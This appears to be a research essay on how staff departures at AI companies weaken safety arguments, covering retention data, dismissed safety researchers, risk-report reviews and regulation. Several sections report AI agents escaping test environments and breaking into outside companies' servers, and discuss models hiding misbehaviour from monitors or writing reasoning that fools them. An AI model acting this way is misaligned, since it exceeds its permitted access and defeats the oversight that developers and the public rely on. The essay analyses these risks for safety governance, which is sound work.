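The most quoted figures come from the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025), which estimated how many new employees were still at each company two years later. It left out xAI (now SpaceXAI) because the company was too new. Its figure for Meta covers the whole company, because Meta's AI staff have no separate LinkedIn page.

The last two columns below are calculated from SignalFire's figures, assuming that people leave at a steady rate and independently of each other, and that safety staff leave as often as everyone else.

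| Company | Still there after two years | Implied loss per year | Chance that at least one of four authors leaves within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 36% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | 39% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 55% |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 59% |

Colleagues often leave together, which makes a team less likely to lose anyone in a given year but more likely to lose everyone at once.

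Anthropic's 11% is not unusually low, since SignalFire (2026) puts annual attrition among engineers at twelve large technology companies at about 9%. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic because new employees tend to leave sooner than long-serving ones. SignalFire's 2026 edition has no newer retention figures for AI companies, and the 80% is getting old. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, it covers people who joined Anthropic between 2021 and early 2023, when the company was far smaller.

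*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) gives newer data from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. In the third quarter of 2026, DeepMind was hiring about two people for each one who left, down from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023. In 2025, Meta hired 3 people for each one who left, OpenAI 5.7 and Anthropic 22.

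These ratios are hard to reconcile with SignalFire's. OODA Loop gives SignalFire's 2025 ratios of engineers hired to engineers who left as 2.68 at Anthropic, 2.18 at OpenAI, 2.07 at Meta and 1.17 at Google. Zeki also reports that Anthropic's research and engineering staff grew by about 152% a year. At that growth rate, a ratio of 2.68 would mean that the number of people leaving in a year was about 90% of the staff Anthropic started with, while Zeki's ratio of 22 would put it at about 7%. Only the lower figure fits SignalFire's own finding that 80% stay for two years.

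A company's ratio of hires to leavers also falls when hiring slows, even if departures don't increase, so the decline in DeepMind's ratio may partly reflect slower growth.

I found little data on xAI beyond a count of its founders, and how long founders stay is a poor guide to how long other employees do. TensorFeed, a little-known site, reports that none of xAI's 11 co-founders remained by April 2026. By contrast, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists all seven co-founders as the first members of a company that will hold special voting shares.

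### Why tenure looks so short

The figures for tenure, or how long current employees have worked at a company, are more alarming. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reports that the investor Paul Kedrosky estimates the median at Anthropic to be roughly nine months. TalentProfile's *OpenAI Talent Pipeline 2026* (2026) gives an average of about 16 months for OpenAI's American staff. TalentProfile is a weak source, but it attributes its data to Business Insider and the workforce data firm Live Data Technologies.

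These numbers are very weak evidence of how often people leave. A workforce that grows by 152% a year doubles about every nine months, so half the staff would have joined within the past nine months even if nobody had ever left. Zeki puts OpenAI's growth at 97% a year, and at that steady rate, average tenure would be about 18 months with no departures. The match is rough because Zeki counts only researchers and engineers, but fast hiring could explain nearly all of the short tenure at both companies.

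Fast hiring makes a safety argument harder to maintain. If half of the company joined in the past nine months, few of an author's colleagues will remember why she set a limit at 40%, so her departure matters more.

### Staff turnover and model releases

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August, Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, roughly one every three months. Someone with nine months' tenure would have seen about three releases at that pace. Based on the retention figures above, a team of four authors has about an 11% chance of losing at least one member in three months at Anthropic, and about an 18% chance at OpenAI.

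Most safety arguments should still have all their authors when the next model comes out. A nuclear plant, by contrast, can outlast its designers' careers. The risk for an AI company comes from reusing an argument. If it uses the same argument, with the same limits, for four releases, the chance of losing at least one of four authors rises to between a third and a half.

DeepMind's inability argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro had a four-month limit, so most of its authors would probably still have been at the company when it expired.

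### Do safety staff leave more often?

Company-wide averages can hide heavy losses in a small team. In 2024 Sherwood News reported on 702 OpenAI employees who had signed an open letter during the 2023 dispute over Sam Altman's brief removal as chief executive. The vast majority had stayed at the company, but the article says half of the AI safety research team had left.

A better measure would follow the people named on a particular piece of work. Zeki did this for AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and found that 13 of the paper's 29 authors had left. The paper came out in 2021, so this is about 11% a year, close to the rate that SignalFire's figure implies for DeepMind. But Nolan adds that, according to the Financial Times, DeepMind had also moved most of the original authors to other work in the year to July 2026. Retention figures don't show such moves,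 yet Robillard's interviews with software developers suggest that people who change teams can be as hard to get answers from as people who leave the company.

### Departures and closed teams

OpenAI has the longest public record of closing safety teams.

| Date | What happened at OpenAI | Who took over the work |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | The Superalignment team closed after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left | Other research teams, with co-founder John Schulman leading alignment research |
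| October 2024 | The AGI Readiness team, which advised on preparing for very capable AI, closed as its head, Miles Brundage, left | Its economists moved under the chief economist, and the others joined various teams |
| February 2026 | The Mission Alignment team closed | Its members moved to other teams, and its head, Josh Achiam, became chief futurist |
| October 2026 | OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni | Not stated in the Associated Press report |

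These announcements mostly covered where people went. A successor also needs to know who took over each promise and unfinished question, and outsiders can rarely find this out.

A successor can leave soon after taking over, as happened with OpenAI's Superalignment team. Pasricha's *Where AI Employees Are Moving* reports that Leike went to Anthropic in May 2024 and that Schulman, who had taken over, followed him in August. Schulman left Anthropic about six months later. Anyone at OpenAI with questions about the team's plans would have needed a new contact after three months.

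One of the team's commitments also changed. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In August 2024 Altman described the commitment as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts across the entire company, which could include much ordinary safety work on current products. The two people best placed to object to the new wording had left by then, though their departures may not have caused the change.

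At other companies, the best-documented departures mostly involve senior researchers outside safety. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, who co-led DeepMind's Gemini models, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, went to Anthropic. Two of Jumper's AlphaFold colleagues soon followed him. In August Demis Hassabis publicly handed day-to-day control of DeepMind to its chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, but Nolan's article names no successor for Shazeer or Jumper.

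Anthropic has also lost people who joined for its safety work. The State of AI, another little-known site, describes the resignation of an employee named Coxon, who had joined earlier in 2026 because of the company's reputation for safety. Coxon called the work sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving ahead. In November 2026, Nolan (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that Anthropic, now a public company, was losing allies who had helped build it. Employees who stayed until they could sell their shares may now have less reason to remain, so older retention figures could be too optimistic.

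### The October 2026 dismissals

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. In its first statement, OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports*, 2026). It did not say what the information was or who had received it.

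The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts on 9 October in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), carried by ABC News. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It said it had dismissed the three researchers for a "breach of trust" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers rejected this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts on X. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate an incident, disclosed in July, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a testing ground and broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting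 safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. According to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

Outsiders can't settle this dispute without knowing what information the researchers shared and what OpenAI's rules allowed.

Of the three researchers' work, Balesni's matters most for safety arguments. He worked with other companies on OpenAI's commitments to preserve people's ability to monitor AI systems. An argument that monitoring will catch a dangerous model depends on that ability, so somebody has to keep checking that it still exists. The Associated Press does not report who took over his work or that of the other two researchers, and the OpenAI statements it quotes don't mention a successor. Balesni's contacts at other companies presumably know part of his work. But the three researchers fear that the way OpenAI communicated about their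 dismissals has discouraged staff from speaking freely, which could make a successor reluctant to ask those contacts.

### Why it is hard to ask people who have left

The simplest way to recover a missing reason is to call the author. Some former employees can help, but their successor may not be able to tell them enough to get a useful answer.

Employees usually promise to keep a company's secrets after they leave, but they can normally still discuss those secrets with the company itself. The greater difficulty is that current staff can't freely share new secrets with them. The successor at the invented company could ask the author where the 40% came from without revealing anything, but asking whether she would worry about a score of 37% with the latest tools would reveal an unreleased result.

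Asking a former employee for help with a safety argument is especially awkward if she works for a competitor. According to Zeki, 25% of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the previous 12 months went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. That is 60% in total, and none of these direct rivals has much reason to let its staff help DeepMind.

DeepMind has used noncompete clauses of 6 to 12 months, according to Fortune (2025). These clauses temporarily stop people from joining a rival, which could make a former employee easier to consult, particularly if the company is still paying them.

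Non-disparagement clauses, which forbid people from criticizing a former employer, mainly limit what outsiders can learn. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements included them, and people who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. After the press reported this, OpenAI removed the clauses from its standard paperwork and released most former staff from them. A former employee bound by such a clause could still tell the company that a safety argument was weak, but might hesitate to tell a regulator or an evaluator such as METR.

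Disputes can end contact between an organization and its former staff. OpenAI defended the October dismissals by saying that its work depends on "a high degree of trust". It seems unlikely to ask the three people it dismissed to explain their old work, and they may not want to help.

Some people come back. Lilian Weng led safety research at OpenAI until late 2024, when she left to co-found the AI company Thinking Machines. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) cites a report that she was rejoining OpenAI in the summer of 2026 to work on AI systems that help improve later ones. She could presumably answer questions about her earlier work, though she would be returning to a different job after almost two years away.

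### Has a departure led to a failed AI safety argument?

None of these reports links a departure to an AI safety argument that failed. The October dismissals came after the Hugging Face incident, so they can't have caused it. The Associated Press does not connect the incident to earlier departures.

Such a case could easily stay hidden, because an outsider would need to know what the argument had assumed, who understood the assumption, and whether anyone noticed when it became false. At the invented company, the only visible result was that the model passed its test.

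## Could a new team maintain the safety reports AI companies publish now?

A new team at Anthropic could follow much of the reasoning in the company's latest safety report. Without the original team's help, it would have more trouble judging how strong the evidence is or knowing when to reconsider the argument. AI companies' internal records may contain more of this information than their published reports do.

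AI companies publish two main kinds of safety report. A system card accompanies a new model and describes its abilities, dangers and safeguards. A risk report covers a company's models on a given date and argues for a conclusion about the danger they pose. Risk reports are closer to safety cases because they connect evidence to an overall claim.

Someone who inherits either kind needs answers to five questions:

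1. Does the company state its assumptions?
2. Can someone find the evidence and repeat the tests?
3. Does the report name an owner?
4. What would make the conclusion lapse?
5. Does the company explain what changed since the last version?

### What Anthropic assumes

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers its models as of 15 July. The most capable were Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that Anthropic calls "Model 2". One section deals with misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic considers whether such a model could use its access inside an organization to help cause a catastrophe, for example by tampering with safety research. It concludes that the risk is low and divides its argument into eight numbered claims.

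The first claim is that models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning roughly the ability to secretly get around Anthropic's checks. Several later claims depend on it. Anthropic has found no serious misbehaviour, which is good evidence that there is none if models can't hide it, but very weak evidence if they can. A successor who learned that a new model was better at hiding misbehaviour would therefore have to recheck most of the argument, and the numbering of the claims would help them do it.

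Anthropic also states an assumption that engineers often leave out. It lists eight ways misalignment could lead to catastrophe, and Claim 7 is that this "threat modeling is sufficient". The hazard list in the GSN standard's example needed the same assumption. The claim is hard to support because nobody can test a list for dangers that nobody has thought of. But a successor who discovers a ninth danger will at least know that it affects Claim 7.

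Other assumptions are about whether a safeguard is on. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in the August report that the filters had been off for these chats over eleven months. An argument that relies on the filters doesn't cover those chats, so whoever maintains the argument needs a record of where the filters were off.

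### Finding the evidence again

Anthropic keeps a large amount of evidence, but its staff have not always known what was in it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

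Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did. The AI agents it used to find the relevant transcripts had missed some. Staff came across these in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident among them. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

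The fourth incident happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, a model that Anthropic's February risk report covered. The company therefore already had evidence relevant to that report in its files, but nobody found it for about seven months. The evidence might not have changed the conclusion, but the authors had no chance to consider it.

Nobody had been looking for the failure in Anthropic's transcripts. Rep. Casar's office pointed out in a letter to Anthropic that the company began reviewing them on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. A new team could inherit every transcript and still miss the one that contradicts the safety argument, unless somebody has the job of searching them.

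Repeating a test also requires an accurate description of it. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) corrected its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, a version of the same model with stronger safeguards. The company had described a change to how it graded one benchmark, but the published scores came from runs without that change. Anyone who followed the original description might have got a different score and wrongly attributed the difference to the model.

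Outsiders have much less to work with. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. The redactions don't stop Anthropic's own staff from maintaining the argument. When Anthropic published a risk update for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April, it gave its internal Stress-Testing Team the text it had redacted.

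METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Even with access to every file, a new employee would still need someone to explain why Anthropic had preferred one interpretation.

### Who owns the conclusion, and when does it lapse?

Four people signed Anthropic's first report of this kind, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), and two others signed an internal review. The title page of the August 2026 report gives only the company's name. Anthropic may well have assigned an owner internally, but an outsider who found a mistake would not know whom to tell.

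Naming a report's authors would only partly help a new team maintain it, because authors leave. Authors are also responsible only for what the report said when it came out, whereas an owner is responsible for whether it is still true.

Anthropic limits how long its conclusion holds by setting a coverage date, and it publishes a new risk report every three to six months, so the argument is reviewed regularly, as British nuclear operators must do with theirs. In the pilot report, Anthropic instead argued that its conclusion also applied to future models within "a specified scope of applicability", according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A scope is more useful than a date when models arrive quickly, because it helps a successor decide whether the old argument covers the new model.

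The August report also lists limitations, such as "Relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale." The list helps a successor know what to worry about, but it would be more useful if each item had a measurement and the level at which somebody must reopen the argument. A successor who reads "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe" learns that models may recognize when someone is testing them, but must still decide how much awareness is too much.

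### What changed between versions?

Anthropic changed its rating of misalignment risk in August. In the system card for its next models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributes the change to "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) gives the same explanation.

The ratings are still surprisingly easy to misread if someone has an old copy:

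| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's document | Rating of misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| February | Risk report | Very low |
| April | Update for Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June, as first published | Mythos 5 system card, summary | Low (a mistake) |
| 25 June | The same summary, corrected | Very low |
| August | Risk report | Low |

Someone who compared the first June summary with the August report would see "low" in both and conclude that nothing had changed, although Anthropic had become more worried. Anyone who has the corrected June card can avoid this mistake, because its changelog gives the date, the old wording, the new wording and the reason in one sentence.

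Changes to the argument are harder to follow than changes to the rating. In the February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), Claim 1 was about what Anthropic expected based on its experience with earlier models and the way it trained them. In the August edition, Claim 1 was that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The new structure may well be better, but a successor following a March note that said "recheck Claim 1 if training changes" would now recheck the wrong claim. A short table matching the old claims to the new ones would fix this.

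Anthropic also updated two of its thresholds between the reports, one for automating AI research and one for biological and chemical weapons, and described both changes at the start of the August edition. This is good practice because a new team needs to know whether a model passed because it was safer or because the threshold had changed.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The comparison with the other two companies is uneven because it relies on OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 and Google DeepMind's inability argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025. Both companies have since released much stronger models, and their newer documents may be better.

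| Question | Anthropic, August 2026 | OpenAI, August 2025 | Google DeepMind, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions stated? | Many, as numbered claims and limitations | Some; OpenAI took the cautious view where it was unsure | Some; reviewers had to define "severe harm" themselves |
| Evidence available? | Extensive inside the company, heavily redacted outside | Some tests were public and others internal | Not clear from the outside review |
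| Owner named? | Only the company on the title page | The company, with an internal advisory group | Not clear from the outside review |
| What makes it lapse? | A coverage date and regular new reports | A major change in the model or its use | Four months, for immediate successors |
| Changes explained? | Yes for ratings and thresholds, less clearly for the argument | Mainly by comparing scores with earlier models | Not clear from the outside review |

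OpenAI's card shows one way to depend less on an uncertain assumption. The company had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the model as if it could and applied the matching safeguards. A successor then doesn't need to know exactly where the danger begins, but does need to know that the safeguards work, and the argument for that may be just as hard to maintain.

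OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 also required a new assessment if a significant change in how the company deployed a model meant that the existing reports no longer reasonably applied. At the invented company, this rule might have made somebody look again when new tools appeared. But the successor would still have had to decide whether the change was significant without knowing about the 10-point allowance.

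The companies clearly have records that they don't publish, and outsiders have seen some of them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. METR wrote that no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. A study like this can show whether an outside team understands a company's argument today, but not whether the company's next safety team will understand it.

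### METR's review of the misalignment argument

The closest thing to a test of Anthropic's August report came in October, when Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR reviewed its misalignment section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and METR didn't change any of its conclusions before publication.

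These reviewers had little besides the document, much as a successor would. METR had more help with its earlier reviews. In 2025 it interviewed key employees, and for its March 2026 review of the sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, it drew on redacted passages, an internal review and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026). Some of those questions may have asked for new information rather than clarification, but capable reviewers with a long report still had a lot to ask.

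In October, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. But it agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or the training meant to give models good aims. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

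METR reached the same rating as Anthropic but relied on different parts of the argument. Anthropic used evidence about training, alignment tests, monitoring and its models' capabilities. METR gave most weight to the evidence about capabilities. A successor who knew only that METR had agreed might assume that the outside reviewers had endorsed the monitoring, when they had raised doubts about it.

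The difference will matter when Anthropic builds a stronger model. If monitoring keeps the risk low, the conclusion may still hold as long as the monitoring works on the new model, but if the risk is low because the model is weak, Anthropic loses part of its argument each time it builds a better one. METR's agreement applies to the models Anthropic had in July, and somebody has to repeat the assessment for each stronger one.

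### How an argument from limited capabilities wears out

METR's work on a related risk shows this happening over nine months. The risk is that AI systems automate research and development, including AI development, faster than people can manage. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of this kind. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* states, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

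In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but couldn't find a limit to the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model in METR's earlier evaluations had solved, although it sometimes misread detailed instructions and made poor choices on a more open-ended research task. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on the trend from earlier models and a little information from Anthropic.

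When evaluators have run out of hard enough tasks, their evidence is weaker than a failed test, and more of the argument depends on judgement, which is the hardest part to hand over. A successor can repeat a failed test on the next model to see whether it still fails. Without one, the successor has to know how the evaluators weighed the trend, which odd mistakes they considered important, and what the company told them.

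By November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible, since an early warning should come before the danger does. But a successor could no longer support the low rating just by arguing that the models were far from the threshold.

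### Visible reasoning as a premise that weakens

Monitoring has a similar problem. Many models write out their reasoning as they work on a task. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that developers typically use one AI agent to monitor another by reviewing both its actions and its written reasoning. An argument that monitors will catch a misbehaving model often includes the premise that this reasoning will reveal what the model is doing.

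In May 2026, AISI judged that existing ways of overseeing AI systems largely worked well, but warned that they depended on properties of current systems, including reasoning in text, that "may not hold as systems are developed further". In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported from AISI's own testing that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". A safety argument that relied on those properties in May would have been weaker by December even if nobody had edited it.

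A modest drop in a monitor's detection rate can greatly increase the chance that it misses every harmful attempt. Part of Anthropic's case is that a misaligned model would probably have to make many harmful attempts, which gives monitors many chances to catch one. Suppose a model makes ten attempts and a monitor has a 30% chance of catching each. The chance that it misses all ten is 0.7^10, or about 3%. If the model's reasoning becomes less informative and the monitor catches only 10% of attempts, that chance rises to about 35%.

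This calculation also assumes that each attempt is an independent chance to catch the model. If the model has learned to write reasoning that fools the monitor, it may get past it on all ten attempts for the same reason, as a single fault defeated the signallers' check on the Cambrian lines.

Training can also weaken the premise. If developers reward a model for how its reasoning looks, it may learn to write harmless-looking text without changing what it does. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* points out that the August report describes exposing visible reasoning to this kind of grading pressure. Whoever is responsible for the monitoring argument therefore needs to hear about changes in training, which another team may have made for unrelated reasons.

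A live link between the argument and its evidence, as in the dynamic safety cases described earlier, could warn the owner that monitors were catching less, but only if someone had already recorded that the argument depended on visible reasoning and how much the monitors had to catch.

### What the law requires

The law now requires the largest developers to write safety documents, update them and keep some of their records. None of the three main sets of rules expressly requires those records to be understandable to a successor.

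The EU's rules come closest to requiring the information a new team would need. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and a code of practice published in July 2025 describes how developers can comply. The code is voluntary, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed it. For each of the most capable models, a signatory must give the EU's AI Office a report that explains why the risks are acceptable. The report must also describe the safety margins the signatory has included and the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold.

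These two requirements would have covered most of what the invented author left out. If she had recorded her 10-point margin and its purpose, her successor would have known why a score of 37% was a problem. But companies give these reports to the regulator and don't have to publish them in full, so outsiders may not be able to tell how well any company has met the requirements.

Signatories to the code must keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments, but they don't have to keep these records in one place, and can wait to compile them until the AI Office asks. If the request comes two years later, the person who knew where everything was may have left.

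California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. If they materially change it, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. The law does much less to preserve the evidence behind that summary. Its main retention rule requires developers that redact a published document to keep the unredacted information for five years.

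New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to replicate them, and to keep those records for as long as they deployed the model plus five years. New employees could have used the same records to repeat the tests. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law, and these amendments appear to have removed the requirement.

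| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary way to comply with the AI Act | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| What developers write | A safety framework and a report on each covered model | A safety framework and a report for each new model | Broadly the same as in California |
| When they update it | When something materially undermines the justification; usually every six months for the most capable models | The framework at least once a year | Broadly the same as in California |
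| What they keep | Detailed documentation, for at least 10 years after release | Unredacted information, for five years | Broadly the same as in California |
| Must a successor be able to understand it? | No, but they must state when the justification would fail | No | No |

The state laws may also change. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress. The bill would have replaced significant parts of state law with federal rules.

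None of these rules include the test that British nuclear inspectors apply to a design authority, which is whether its current staff understand the design. An AI company could therefore meet its legal duties with a complete archive that nobody on its staff could explain.

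## What should frontier AI safety documentation record, and who should own it?

When a company releases a new model, it can update the previous model's safety argument or write a new one. A team that always starts from scratch may see little point in recording its reasons, so the company has to choose between the two approaches before it decides what to record.

### Rewrite the argument or maintain it?

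The best reason to rewrite a safety case from scratch is that it makes people think. Anyone who has to work out again how good at hacking a model can safely be will ask what tools its users have now, and would probably have noticed the problem that the successor at the hypothetical company missed. Rewriting also trains people. Bloomfield suggested that engineers come to understand a system by struggling to write its safety case. If so, a company that writes four a year gives many employees that experience. A new author also has less reason to defend an old belief, such as Ansaldo's faith in the signallers' check.

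The best reason to maintain a safety argument rather than rewrite it is that a rewrite can omit known problems. A new author who never hears that the harder test gave erratic scores may adopt it. A rewrite can also hide a lower standard. Suppose the next model scores 43%. An author under pressure to release it could make a respectable case for a limit of 45%, and readers of the new document wouldn't see that the limit used to be 40%. If the company maintains one argument, readers can see the change and somebody has to justify it.

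An author with a deadline will probably copy most of the previous document, whatever the policy is. The new document then repeats the old numbers without anyone reconsidering them, and without the reasons for them if nobody recorded those.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice, requires a developer to complete a full risk assessment before releasing a model, but the developer needn't repeat parts of earlier assessments that are "still appropriate". It can also argue that a new model is at least as safe as an older reference model, if it justifies the comparison. This saves work, but several models may then depend on one old argument, so the company needs a list of the arguments that rely on it.

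*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) rates how quickly different kinds of assurance go out of date. Findings about what a model can do go out of date fastest, because people keep discovering new prompting methods and ways around safeguards. Findings about the surrounding systems, such as logging and access controls, last longer, and findings about who makes decisions last longest. These ratings are judgements, not measurements, but they suggest rewriting the claims about a model's abilities for each release and maintaining the rest.

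A company can keep the old reasons for a claim when a new author rewrites it. The new author could work out the limit before reading the old record, then compare the two. Someone who has already seen the old limit will tend to settle near it. Suppose the new author decides that danger starts at 48% and that new tools may add 15 points, which gives a limit of 33%. In the old record, danger starts at 50% and new tools may add 10 points, which gives 40%. The two-point disagreement about where danger starts is probably a difference in judgement. The five-point disagreement about tools needs an explanation, because either the tools have improved or one of the authors has missed something. Nobody seems to have tested this method on safety arguments.

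### A record for one claim

The fictional author could have written the record below on the day of the release. The record includes a few new details, such as the number of tasks in the test.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model scores below 40% on the network-hacking test, so it is too weak to do serious harm. It scored 22%. |
| Reason for the limit | 50 (where danger starts) − 10 (what new tools may add) = 40 |
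| Assumptions | Danger starts at 50%. This is my own estimate, from two earlier models. New tools add no more than 10 points. The most so far is 8. |
| Rejected alternatives | A limit of 45%, which leaves too little room for tools. A harder test, because its scores varied too much between runs. |
| Known doubts | Danger could start as low as 42%. The model would still pass, because the limit would be 32%. Only 3 of the 100 tasks involve moving between computers inside a network. Rewording the instructions changes the score. |
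| Evidence | Test run 118, in the team's archive, with everything needed to repeat it |
| No longer valid if | A tool adds more than 10 points; new evidence puts the danger point below 50%; anyone retrains the model or changes the test; or six months pass |
| Owner and deputy | Cyber testing lead (now Maya). Deputy: security research lead (now Tom), in another team. |

The doubt about 42% includes a calculation so that a successor can tell when the doubt matters. At a score of 22%, it makes no difference which estimate is right. But a later model that scored 35% would pass under the author's main estimate and fail under her pessimistic one, so somebody would have to settle which is right before releasing it.

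The conditions include a number wherever possible, because it is harder to argue about whether a number exceeds a limit than about what a word like "materially" means. Companies that sign the EU code, for example, must update their report if something materially undermines its justification, such as access to additional tools, and people can argue about which changes qualify.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar rule for outside audits of AI companies. Each audit finding would include its assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one fails, because an accurate conclusion can become misleading "within days or weeks". The paper also proposes continuous automatic checks of things that change quickly, reviews after major events, and occasional deep assessments of things that change slowly, such as safety culture.

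A company also has to decide in advance what happens when a record lapses. A busy team may ignore a lapse that only triggers an email. At the invented company, a lapse could stop staff from approving more tools until the owner signs a new record. That is easier to enforce than withdrawing the model, although withdrawal may sometimes be necessary.

The owner's entry gives both a role and a name. The name tells people whom to ask, and listing the role means the company has a vacancy to fill when that person leaves. It also helps to name anyone whose judgement the limit depends on. Buhl and colleagues' 2024 sample safety case names the experts consulted about where danger begins.

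Whoever revises the record should keep the old version and note the date of the change and the reason for it. After an accident, investigators will want to know what the company believed at the time.

### Keeping the evidence usable

The evidence entry is useful only if someone can run the test again. The EU code calls an evaluation reproducible if people can get consistent results using the same data, code, methods and conditions. For the hacking test, the company would need to keep at least five things.

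| What to keep | Why a successor needs it |
|---|---|
| Model weights, the numbers that training produces | To find out whether a score changed because of the model or because of the test |
| Test code, including the code that marks the answers | Stricter or looser marking changes the score |
| Prompts | The author already knew that rewording them mattered |
| Settings, such as the tools attached and the number of attempts allowed | A model with ten attempts at each task will usually score higher than one with a single attempt |
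| Transcripts of what the model did | A model that refused to try may be more capable than its score suggests |

The number of tasks matters too, because scores vary by chance. If the model has an independent 22% chance of success on each of 100 tasks, roughly seven in ten repeat tests will give scores between 18% and 26%. A successor who gets 25% therefore has no reason to think anything has changed.

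Developers should keep the full set of transcripts, because a small sample could leave out the ones a successor needs. The EU code requires developers to give the regulator at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, and more if it asks. Only 3 of the invented test's 100 tasks involve moving between computers, so a successor investigating that doubt would have about a 14% chance of finding even one relevant transcript in a random sample of five.

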